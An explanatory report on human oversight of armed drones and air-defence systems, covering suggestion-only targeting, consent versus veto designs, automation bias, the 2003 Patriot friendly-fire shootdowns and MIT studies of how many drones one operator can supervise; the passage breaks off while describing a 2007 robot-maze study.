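# Machine-suggested targets and the limits of one operator supervising several drones

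## What it means for a drone to suggest a target

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a weapon or is itself a weapon, and that people direct from a distance. Older models such as the American Predator need a crew of two, one to fly and one to work the sensors. Software has since taken over much of the flying and some of the sensor work. It can search video for vehicles or rocket launchers, label what it finds and put a candidate target on an operator's screen. In a suggestion-only design the software stops there, and a person must approve each target before any strike.

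Politicians, technology companies and generals like to describe the person who approves the target as a "human in the loop", usually to reassure people. In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) attacks the phrase, objecting that it sets no standard for what the person does. An operator who is asleep is still in the loop. How much protection the approval gives depends on what the operator can see, how long they have to look, and what else needs their attention at that moment.

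### The steps of a strike

US forces divide an attack on a target that turns up at short notice into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) illustrates them with an air raid on Baghdad. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, a report placed Saddam Hussein in one of the city's neighbourhoods. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber turned towards it, and by 3 p.m. its bombs had left a large crater. US soldiers captured Hussein alive that December, so either the report was wrong or he had already left. The steps also apply to attacks planned well in advance. *Autonomous weapons* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2018) uses them to examine what an F-16 pilot does in a planned raid on a military compound.

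In an attack, a person or a machine has to find an object, identify it, select it as a target, authorise the attack, fire, and assess the result. The three common arrangements divide these steps as follows.

| Step | Human in the loop (suggestion-only) | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Software searches | Software searches | Software searches |
| Identify | Software proposes a label, a person checks it | Software labels, a person may check | Software labels |
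| Select | Software nominates, a person accepts or rejects | Software selects, a person may overrule | Software selects |
| Authorise | A person, for each target | No approval needed; a person can stop the strike | No one, after the decision to launch |
| Fire | Only after approval | Software, unless a person stops it | Software |
| Assess | A person, with software's help | A person, with software's help | Software, or people afterwards |

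US policy calls the three "semi-autonomous", "human-supervised" and "autonomous", and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these names to the loop terms. Weapons that can fire without human approval for each shot have existed for decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx gun and the Aegis system on warships, the Patriot air-defence missile, and the Harpy, a munition that circles until it finds a target. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, notes that militaries have so far used such systems mainly against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. The "identify" step is much harder for a drone that looks for vehicles and people on the ground.

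A suggestion-only drone belongs in the first column because it cannot act on a suggestion without approval. People often call it "on the loop" because the operator watches aircraft that fly themselves, which looks like supervision. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) separates the control of a drone into nested loops, with an inner one that keeps the aircraft stable, a middle one for navigation, and an outer one for the mission and its sensors or weapons. One person can therefore be on the loop for flying and in the loop for strikes. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) makes the same point with an air-to-air missile, the AMRAAM. A pilot decides to release the missile, which then works out its own intercept course with nobody in that loop.

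Legal writing adds to the confusion. DiNapoli cites a law review definition that counts anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm as "in the loop", including people others would call "on the loop". Asking what would happen if the operator did nothing settles most cases. The operator is in the loop for a strike if the weapon would not fire, and at best on the loop if it would.

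### Consent, veto and the levels between

Engineers describe the same difference as management by consent versus management by exception. Under management by consent, the automation acts only after a person approves. For example, the drone marks a truck and circles until the operator says yes. Under management by exception, the automation announces an action and carries it out unless a person vetoes it in time. In this case, the drone marks the truck and fires after thirty seconds unless the operator presses "stop".

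Both styles are points on a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew up for remotely controlled underwater vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The version below groups the levels as Cummings and colleagues do and gives a drone example for each.

| Level | What the computer does | In a drone strike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator searches raw video |
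| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Software marks every vehicle in view |
| 3 | Offers a selection of options | Software marks the three likeliest launchers |
| 4–5 | Suggests one option and acts if the person approves (consent) | Software proposes one launcher and waits |
| 6 | Suggests one option and acts unless the person vetoes it in time (exception) | Software proposes one launcher and starts a countdown |
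| 7–10 | Decides and acts alone | Software strikes, and may or may not report it |

The psychologist Raja Parasuraman, working with Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, later pointed out that a machine can have a different level of automation at each stage of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A suggestion-only drone might be at level 5 for the choice to strike but near the top of the scale for the search, in which case the operator judges only what the software displays. The software may mark a launcher but not the family sheltering behind it.

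Some experimental evidence supports consent. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) report that Ruff and co-workers compared manual control, consent and exception in a simulated search for targets, and that consent had clear advantages over the other two. Cummings and colleagues add that Ruff's operators, who handled up to four aircraft, also understood the situation best under consent. But consent requires the operator to answer every request. For scheduling the tasks of several drones, exception sometimes produced better performance, although Cummings and Mitchell (2006) found signs that operators who used it relied too much on the machine.

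When suggestions arrive faster than an operator can check them, the power to approve strikes can become something close to a power to veto them. Suppose a proper check takes two minutes, enough to replay the video, compare it with a map and look for civilians nearby, and a suggestion arrives every thirty seconds. In an hour, the operator receives 120 suggestions and has time to check 30. The operator can let the other 90 lapse, as the design intends, and explain to a commander why 90 possible targets got away, or can approve whatever looks normal and pause only when something looks wrong. In the second case, the operator still formally approves every strike, but in practice strikes go ahead by default and the operator only occasionally objects.

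Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, expect operators under this kind of pressure to bundle decisions and approve a batch of suggestions at once, which they describe as a de facto "human on the loop". They base this forecast on psychology, not measurement. DiNapoli gives an existing example, the Army's C-RAM gun, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time that a former operator described the job as just pressing the button that authorises the weapon. Such a minimal check is easier to defend when the target is an incoming shell than when it is a person.

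### Why people stop checking

Time pressure is only part of the problem, because people check less even when they have time. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it does not flag, instead of checking for oneself. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid fails to flag it. For example, the drone's software does not mark a school bus beside the target, and the operator does not look for one. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. For example, the software labels a tractor as a launcher, and the operator approves the target although the plough is visible on the screen.

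Skitka's team put 80 students through a simple flight simulation. The students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving circle while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges were always right. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was in front of them.

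The students rated the aid as less reliable than it was (about 81 or 82 per cent, when the true figure was 94), so blind faith does not explain this. The aid's users responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others, but it made them worse at the events where it failed. The participants were undergraduates with nothing at stake, so the figures should not be applied to trained crews, but this is the pattern to worry about in a machine that is usually right about targets.

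Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means checking a system too little because it has seemed reliable. For example, a drone operator might stop opening the second camera view after two hundred good suggestions. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, which is about doctors, identifies the end of a shift as another risk.

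Three more terms describe the operator's state. Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. A drone operator who has it knows that the truck on the screen has left the depot, is carrying people, and will reach the market in three minutes. Workload is the mental and physical demand of a task relative to what the person can supply, and it rises steeply when two drones request approval while a third is losing its radio link. The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection as a person keeps watching for rare events, as when an operator in the fifth hour of watching an empty road misses a child who walks onto it. An operator can therefore perform badly because there is too much to do or almost nothing to do, and giving a bored operator more drones may overload them.

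### More aircraft or more decisions

Discussions of drone staffing usually ask how many aircraft one person can handle, an estimate the literature calls fan-out. The number of decisions per hour also puts pressure on the operator, and it doesn't necessarily rise with the number of aircraft. Ten drones over open desert might produce two suggestions in an hour, while a single drone over a city at war might produce sixty. The desert operator has to keep track of ten positions and fuel states and stay awake, but the city operator has only a minute for each life-or-death judgement.

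Porat and colleagues show that the number of drones one operator can supervise depends heavily on the task. They worked with experienced military drone operators in a simulated control room. When five of these operators monitored the health readings of five aircraft by hand, checking one aircraft took five minutes, and they called the work exhausting within an hour. A better display cut the check to two minutes. Across the whole series of studies, they concluded that one operator could supervise up to 15 aircraft with moderate automation but could control the missions and sensors of only three. Cummings and colleagues report that in one set of simulations, operators with a light workload did well whatever decision aid they had, but their performance fell under a heavy workload. A claim about how many armed drones one person can handle therefore means little unless it includes how often that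 person must decide whether to approve a strike.

### The dispute over suggestion-only designs

Defenders of the approval step want a person to judge context that sensors miss and to answer for the result. The law of armed conflict places its duties on people. As Kathleen Lawand, then head of the arms unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross, said in a statement DiNapoli quotes, "It is humans who apply the law and are obliged to respect it." In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch objects on related grounds to weapons that select and engage targets from sensor data instead of human input.

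The other hope is that the operator will catch the software's errors, but the benefit varies widely. If the software is wrong about 10 targets in 100 and the operator spots eight of those errors, two wrong strikes remain. If the operator follows wrong advice as often as Skitka's students did, six or seven remain.

Critics answer that the approval step takes too much time. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that adversaries may let their machines act without human approval, and that a side that still requires it will then be slower. Jamming is a more concrete problem, since a drone that has lost its link cannot receive approval. Michael Carey, in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), argues that approval needs a link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. To Carey,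 approving machine-generated targets within seconds only passes off the machine's judgement as a human's. He argues that commanders should instead decide beforehand how much autonomy each drone may use in each area, and for how long.

This is a strong argument against relying on approval everywhere, but a weaker one against using it at all. Carey accepts that approval can still work where drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam, or where the pace is slow. The alternative also has a gap, because a commander who marks a field as empty of civilians at noon cannot see who walks into it at one o'clock. Carey concedes that the hard part is keeping such maps correct as the battle moves.

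Staffing is a less obvious pressure than speed or jamming, and it exists in peacetime too. When Cummings and colleagues compared earlier simulations, operators who had some automated navigation and had to approve actions in advance could usually handle no more than four or five aircraft. Operators handled eight to twelve only when automation in the mission or navigation loop could act unless they vetoed it. The comparison is rough, because the team assigned the levels of automation afterward to studies designed for other purposes. Still, an air force that wants one person to run ten armed drones has a reason to replace the operator's approval with a veto.

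## Patriot missile crews with a veto in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that the US Army first fielded in 1984. A battery has a radar, launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where two soldiers sit at radar screens. The system could fire on its own unless someone stopped it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and, by mistake, at two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. British and American investigators studied both mistakes, as did an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the 1970s, so they are unusually well documented for failures of this kind of weapon.

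### How a battery chose its targets

The Patriot's computer classifies the objects its radar detects, mainly by how they fly. It also uses "identification friend or foe" (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded radio signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. Missiles don't reply, so the software treats the lack of a reply as one sign of a missile, although a friendly jet with a broken transponder doesn't reply either. The crew sees the classification as a symbol on a screen.

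Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that a battery in semi-automatic mode cannot fire until an operator authorises it, which is management by consent. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it, which is management by exception. Operators can also abort an interceptor in flight. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the manufacturer, Raytheon, has described the system as automated with "man-in-the-loop" override, but a person who can only override is on the loop.

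The psychologist John Hawley learned from a Raytheon engineer that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft fly. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace, and Hawley's early studies suggested that its software handled ambiguous cases too poorly to fire at aircraft without human approval. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but in the 1991 Gulf War they switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for people to control each step. Hawley says the Army came home overconfident and then reduced its crews' training and experience. He warned of trouble in a 1992 paper, without effect.

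### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2:48 a.m. local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names its crew as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator. According to the ministry's inquiry summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they launched, killing Main and Williams instantly.

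Almost everything the soldiers could check pointed the wrong way:

- The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not just the threat known from Iraq, and it was broad enough to fit a jet starting its descent.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure, which the cockpit instruments did not show.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler IFF signal that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used.
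- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider picture of the air traffic.

The British board of inquiry thought that this wider picture would have made the soldiers more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working. It also concluded that a delay in firing would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

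The ministry does not state which mode the battery was in, but it describes a crew that decided to fire and launched the missile. Hawley instead attributes the shooting to the Army's reliance on automatic operation. If the ministry's description is right, the soldiers had much the same power as the operator of a suggestion-only drone, and they approved a mistaken target.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

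After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any further launch. According to Hawley, they left batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could be fired until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

Ten days later, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two US Navy F/A-18s back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* from a raid near Karbala. According to US Central Command's findings, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later the crew of another battery, closer to the front, also thought they had detected a missile and concluded that they were its target. Each unit's report made the other units more confident that they were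 tracking a missile.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) adds details from Army sources, some of them unnamed. Robert Riggs, a television reporter, had travelled with the battery that fired but left before the shooting. The sources told him that the battery's screens showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery. The soldiers could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone had checked, and one of them killed White.

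The accounts differ on whether anyone decided to fire. Central Command found that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, the officer in charge there, the tactical director, said only "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant to prepare for a shot. The batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Riggs's sources describe the same order and automatic launch. If they and Hawley are right, nobody chose to fire at that moment. Under the standby rule, an officer in effect had to consent to a launch by readying the launchers, rather than veto it, but could do so without realising that a missile would fire.

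The agreement between the batteries was also weaker evidence than it looked. Hawley attributes the missile track to electromagnetic interference. There was no missile, so the interceptor, which carries its own seeker, found the F/A-18 instead. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks", so several batteries could share one error. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, a Raytheon executive says that the two soldiers in a control station have exactly the same display in a busy battle. One may therefore notice the other's mistake at the controls, but has no better view of what is in the sky.

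A battery about 100 miles to the south nearly shot down the other F/A-18. According to Riggs, its screens also showed a ballistic missile and it had orders to launch, but the battery was farther from the supposed threat. Its officers used the extra time to look at the flight data, and held fire.

### Misclassification, trust and boredom

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same month, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, which was only about one for every 20,000 sorties but nearly a fifth of the eleven targets it fired at.

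Riggs reports that false missile tracks ran into the hundreds. Even 200, against nine real missiles, would mean that more than 95 per cent of the missile symbols were false, so a symbol alone was poor evidence of a missile. But crews dismissed most of the false tracks, so the percentage is a poor guide to the odds that a track as convincing as White's was false.

The panel found that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that data links between air-defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". Such failures have continued. In 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two US F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. Investigators found that the cruiser's captain had "low situational awareness", according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

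The Defense Science Board and the British inquiry also criticised the Army's training, which had taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. Automation bias usually describes a habit that people develop on their own, as Skitka's students did, but here the training had encouraged it.

Hawley led the Army's study of the human role in the failures, which began when a general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He answered that people are very bad at this. Someone who only monitors a system loses track of the situation, notices trouble late, and then has to work out what is happening before intervening. Rote drills don't help much with situations they didn't cover. Hawley concluded that an automatic weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even with a person at the controls. He had warned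 of this for a decade and had a stake in being right, but two independent inquiries also found fault with the training.

Ding puts more of the blame on how the Army bought the software. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither fixed the fault nor told trainees about it. The Army and Raytheon also put off most testing with real operators until it was too late to change the design. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have done much better, given how little time and information the crews had. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly argues that the conditions for overseeing newer weapons are largely fixed before anyone fields the weapons.

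This is convincing for the Tornado, because training could not have replaced the missing data link, but less so for the F/A-18. Pressing a tab would have shown a speed reading, and a tactical director who remembered what "ready" meant in automatic mode could have held back the order.

### What the Army changed

The US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, responded to White's death by barring the batteries from firing without specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. Hawley says that this made Patriot ineffective, because a ballistic missile often arrives before permission does. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the rule was never tested against one. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

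The Army also added oversight to the chain of decisions before a launch, upgraded the software and displays, and began teaching crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. But it did not lengthen training by much, and soldiers still moved on before they became experts. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still happened in later tests, especially when events departed from the script.

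Distrusting the system can also be dangerous. According to Riggs's sources, the day after White's death, the battery that had killed him saw fifteen ballistic missiles on its screens at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer believed the system and did nothing. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. If one had been a real missile, doing nothing could have got the crew killed.

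### Why missile defence may need a veto

An Iraqi missile travelling at three times the speed of sound covers roughly 60 kilometres in a minute. If twenty arrive together, a crew that must approve each interception may still be working on the first few when the others land. Despite his findings, even Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against such a salvo, and he warns that operators who supervise too closely can interfere. The Defense Science Board agreed that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic design, although it wanted more operator control in conditions like those in Iraq. Many rules on autonomous weapons therefore treat interceptors as a separate class.

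This is a good argument for a veto against ballistic missiles, but not against everything that software labels as a missile. Patriots shot down both aircraft after the software mislabelled them as missiles. The safety of a defensive exemption depends on how accurately targets are classified. The exemption is also easier to defend when hundreds of missiles are coming through nearly empty airspace than when nine come over a month among 41,000 friendly flights.

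### How far the lesson carries to drones

Operators using a drone to search for ground targets have much less reason to rush than the Patriot crews did. A parked rocket launcher is not about to hit the operator, and the drone can usually circle while someone checks the target. Waiting may let a target escape, and jamming may cut the link, but neither puts the operator a minute from death, as the Patriot crews believed they were. The operator can also check the label against video. The southern battery's decision to hold fire suggests that more time and another source of information can affect whether a crew fires.

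On the ground, however, civilians carry no transponders, and harmless vehicles can outnumber targets as heavily as friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles over Iraq. Suppose software scans 10,000 vehicles, five of them launchers, finds all five and wrongly labels one in every thousand of the rest. It will suggest about fifteen targets, about ten of them harmless. An operator who has learned to trust a system that classifies about 99.9 per cent of vehicles correctly would approve most of its suggestions, and about two-thirds of those approvals would be wrong.

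Requiring human approval is therefore no guarantee against failures like the Patriot's. The crew that shot down the Tornado appears to have approved the launch based on a wrong label and the lack of a transponder signal. A drone operator who has a minute to decide and sees only a cropped image and the software's label would be in much the same position.

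## One operator and four armed drones in the MIT simulation

The Patriot crews ran one weapon system and had very little time. An operator supervising several drones may have longer for each decision, but can attend to only one drone at a time. In the mid-2000s, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), partly funded by Boeing, tried to work out how many armed drones one person could supervise. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) set out a formula and applied it to an experiment in which each participant ran four simulated strike drones.

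### The fan-out formula

They started from fan-out, an estimate that Olsen and Goodrich had proposed for ground robots. It needs two measurements. Neglect time is how long an operator can ignore a vehicle before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring it back to an acceptable level, including the time spent working out what is wrong. More autonomy lengthens neglect time, which gives the operator free time. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) observed in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* that the trend was to use that time to supervise more robots.

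While one drone flies alone, the operator can help others. Each of them takes up one interaction time, so the number that fit is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Adding the first drone gives:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

In a hypothetical case, a drone can patrol for eight minutes before it needs new instructions, which take one minute to give. The operator can instruct eight other drones while the first one patrols, so the fan-out is nine.

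This estimate is generous because it assumes that the operator works through every minute of a nine-minute cycle and that each of the nine drones needs help exactly when the operator finishes with the one before. Cummings and Mitchell describe it as the limit for a theoretically perfect system in which people cause no delays.

The answer also depends heavily on what the operator has to do at each visit. If every visit includes two minutes checking a proposed target, on top of the minute for new instructions, interaction time rises to three minutes. Fan-out then falls from nine to about 3.7, even though the drones fly as well as before.

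### Adding the time that drones spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell's addition was wait time, which is how long a vehicle that needs attention goes without it. A drone may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one. It may also wait because the operator has lost track of the situation and doesn't know that anything is wrong, which can last from seconds to minutes. (A drone also waits while the operator is thinking about it, but they count that as part of the interaction time.) They put the two kinds of waiting below the line:

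fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

If each drone in the invented example waits two minutes for the operator's attention, capacity falls from nine drones to about 3.7, or 8 / (1 + 2) + 1. Better autonomy that doubled the neglect time to 16 minutes would recover only part of that loss, raising capacity to about 6.3.

The change makes good sense for problems the operator has not noticed. If the operator spends two minutes looking at the wrong part of the screen, no drone benefits, and a one-minute visit in effect takes three. The change makes less sense for queues, because when drone B waits behind drone A, the operator is doing useful work on A, which the formula already counts as A's interaction time. Counting it again as B's wait makes the estimate too low. Cummings and Mitchell observe that the second vehicle's time in the queue is effectively the first one's interaction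 time. They offer the revised formula as a more conservative upper limit, not an exact prediction, but because it counts some minutes twice, that limit can fall below the number of drones people actually manage.

### How the experiment worked

Participants sat at a workstation with a map on one screen and the mission schedule on another. Each supervised four drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. Each drone took off with a route and a list of targets and flew itself. The operator had to follow its progress, change the plan when something unexpected happened and, in most versions of the experiment, arm and fire its weapons. A simulated superior also sent questions by chat.

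Twelve people took part, ten men and two women, aged between 20 and 42. Nine were serving officers or members of an officer training corps, and nine had some flying experience, but none had operated a military drone. After 90 to 120 minutes of training and a practice test, each did two 30-minute sessions. Both sessions included events that required replanning, such as a new target appearing or a fault forcing a drone to turn back. The calmer session had seven of these events. The busier one had 13, and two or three could arrive within a minute. The simulation ran several times faster than real time to fit a strike of several hours into half an hour.

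The researchers assigned three participants to each of four levels of automation:

| Level | What the operator saw | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A text table of targets and times | The operator |
| Passive | The same information as a colour-coded timeline | The operator |
| Active | The timeline, with busy periods highlighted and advice on moving strike times | The operator |
| Superactive | The timeline, with a warning before each arming and firing | The computer, unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds |

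The superactive level is management by exception. The active level resembles a suggestion-only design, and the MIT team placed it at level 4 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Its suggestions concerned the timing of strikes. If two drones were due to fire at the same moment, the software might advise the operator to ask for a later deadline for one of them. At all four levels, the targets came from a commander's order, so no participant had to judge whether software had mistaken a tractor for a launcher. The experiment instead measured whether someone running four drones has any attention left for that kind of judgement.

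### Most of the waiting went unnoticed

A drone counted as waiting when it needed the operator and was no longer advancing the mission. It might be circling a target it was ready to fire at, or flying through an area covered by enemy defences. On average, drones waited for about 82 seconds while the operator dealt with them, 35 seconds in a queue, and 264 seconds because the operator had not realised they needed attention. The last figure varied widely, with a standard deviation of 240 seconds.

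Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the calmer session and 72 per cent in the busier one, while queues accounted for only 5 and 11 per cent (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, a longer report on the same experiment). This matters for staffing because an operator with a queue knows about the overload and can ask a colleague to take over a drone, but one who has forgotten that a drone is circling over its target has no reason to ask for help.

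The size of the unnoticed share depends partly on how Mitchell and colleagues sorted the delays. They could not directly observe whether an operator had noticed a problem, so they reconstructed each session from mouse clicks, aircraft positions, screenshots and their own notes. They recorded interaction when the operator was working on the drone, and a queue when the operator was busy with another drone and turned to the waiting one soon afterwards. They classified all other delays as lost situation awareness, though some may have been hesitation or a deliberate decision to leave one drone for later. The 2008 article describes the category more narrowly, as time when a drone had a problem and the operator was not engaged in another task.

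Operators whose drones waited unnoticed for longer scored much worse. The correlation was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, compared with −0.59 for time in queues. Part of the link comes from how the two were measured, since a missed target both lowered the score and added 30 seconds to the recorded wait. The time operators spent dealing with drones had no significant relationship with the score.

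Cummings and Mitchell then put the waiting times from the busier session into their formula. Predicted capacity fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the level of automation. It fell least at the superactive level, where the computer did all the arming and firing. Even there, drones waited for operators who had missed a change to the plan.

### How advice on timing backfired

The researchers expected the active level to do well because they thought advice about upcoming busy periods would spare operators some work while keeping them involved enough to know what was going on. But in the busier session, the active level produced the worst scores and the longest total waits.

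The software highlighted moments in the next 15 minutes when several drones would need attention at once, and operators spent their spare time trying to clear every one. They asked for more changes to strike times than the other groups did. Each suggested change solved one clash but could create another later, which operators then tried to clear too. Meanwhile, they failed to notice drones that already had problems. Large queues formed late in the session, when several difficult changes of plan arrived. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that the operators in this group were not effectively controlling even their four drones.

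The finding is a warning for designers of scheduling aids, but groups of three are very weak evidence, because one unusual participant makes up a third of the group. Across all four levels, the differences in unnoticed waiting were not statistically significant, and the difference between the active and superactive levels in the busier session was only just significant (p = 0.046). Cummings and Mitchell warn that the small number of participants limits how far the results apply elsewhere.

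The comparison between the two sessions is more reliable because all 12 participants did both. Queueing and unnoticed waiting both rose clearly when plans changed more often, with the number of drones fixed at four, but the rise in the unnoticed share from 63 to 72 per cent could have been due to chance.

### Better scores and more wrong targets

Superactive operators did best on several measures. In the busier session, they scored significantly higher than the active group but not significantly higher than the manual or passive groups. An air force that looked only at the average score might conclude that it should let the computer fire and give the operator a veto.

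But Mitchell and colleagues also counted strikes on targets that operators should have spared. The commander's order marked some targets as not to be destroyed, and under the superactive level drones destroyed friendly targets by mistake more often. The computer fired when a drone was armed, over its assigned target and inside its time window. The operator had to judge whether the strike was still appropriate, and if the operator did nothing for 30 seconds, it went ahead. At the other levels, an operator who had lost track of a drone usually left it circling, which wasted time and could mean a missed target but did not by itself destroy anything.

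The superactive group scored well even though the scoring system deducted heavily for wrong targets. Patriot's record in Iraq similarly combined good overall results with a few disastrous errors. When the researchers set the penalty points, they made a moral and military judgement about how many destroyed radars make up for one destroyed friendly vehicle.

### Earlier experiments with consent and veto

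In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared consent, in which the operator approves the machine's proposals, with a veto, and found in favour of consent. The MIT team compared a veto over firing with three arrangements in which the operator fired by hand, so the two results conflict less directly than they seem to.

According to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Ruff's team found that operators' trust in less reliable automation fell as the number of drones rose, but improved when they took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions. Dixon, Wickens and Chang concluded that one person could fully control two drones if the automation was reliable. But performance fell as the workload increased, even with perfectly reliable automation.

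Requiring an operator's consent does not always prevent mistaken strikes. In a system that Dunlap and colleagues developed in 2006, armed drones proposed plans that could include both routes and target assignments, and the operator could accept a plan, reject it or submit another. This is much closer to a suggestion-only design than anything in the MIT experiment. The team tested the system with four, six and eight drones and settled on a limit of four. In one experiment, operators fell into "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and under the higher levels of automation they killed more of the objects that were not targets, even though their approval was still required.

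A reasonable reading of these studies is that consent protects best when the operator has few enough drones to take part in the planning.

### Sixteen missiles and the 70 per cent threshold

One operator can supervise more vehicles when they need very little input. Cummings and Guerlain tested people on supervising up to 16 Tactical Tomahawks, cruise missiles that an operator can redirect in flight. The operators mainly monitored the missiles and redirected them when the battle changed. They could handle up to 12, but their performance dropped at 16.

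Supervising 12 missiles is different from supervising 12 armed drones. The missiles flew and navigated themselves, and a fast, one-way weapon leaves little time or fuel for an operator to intervene. A drone that searches for targets can circle for hours and need a decision from the operator, then another ten minutes later.

"Utilisation" is the share of operating time that an operator spends looking, thinking or acting on a task. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies, including Cummings and Guerlain's Tomahawk study, that support 70 per cent as a rough limit, because people who were busy for more of the time than that performed significantly worse.

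In the invented example, the threshold would cut the limit from nine drones to six, even before accounting for waiting time. Each drone needs one minute of the operator's time in every nine, so nine drones would keep the operator busy 100 per cent of the time, seven would take 78 per cent and six would take 67 per cent.

As a staffing rule, 70 per cent is more useful for ruling out obvious overload than for confirming that everything is fine. Cummings and Mitchell call utilisation a gross measure because it lumps together different kinds of work, and they point out that people also lose situation awareness when they are bored. They describe unnoticed waiting in the MIT experiment as building up when the operator had no other task. An operator who is busy 40 per cent of the time would meet the 70 per cent rule but could still leave a drone circling for four minutes.

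### Whether the formulas predict anything

In *Predicting Controller Capacity*, the formula estimated capacity from sessions in which everyone had four drones. Nobody ran the same sessions with two or eight drones, so the experiment could not show whether the estimates were right. Crandall and Cummings (2007) varied the number of robots in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*. Twelve people sent teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots into a maze to fetch objects. Before a robot could pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map, a stand-in for identifying an object in video. After eight minutes the maze "blew up" with any robots still inside.

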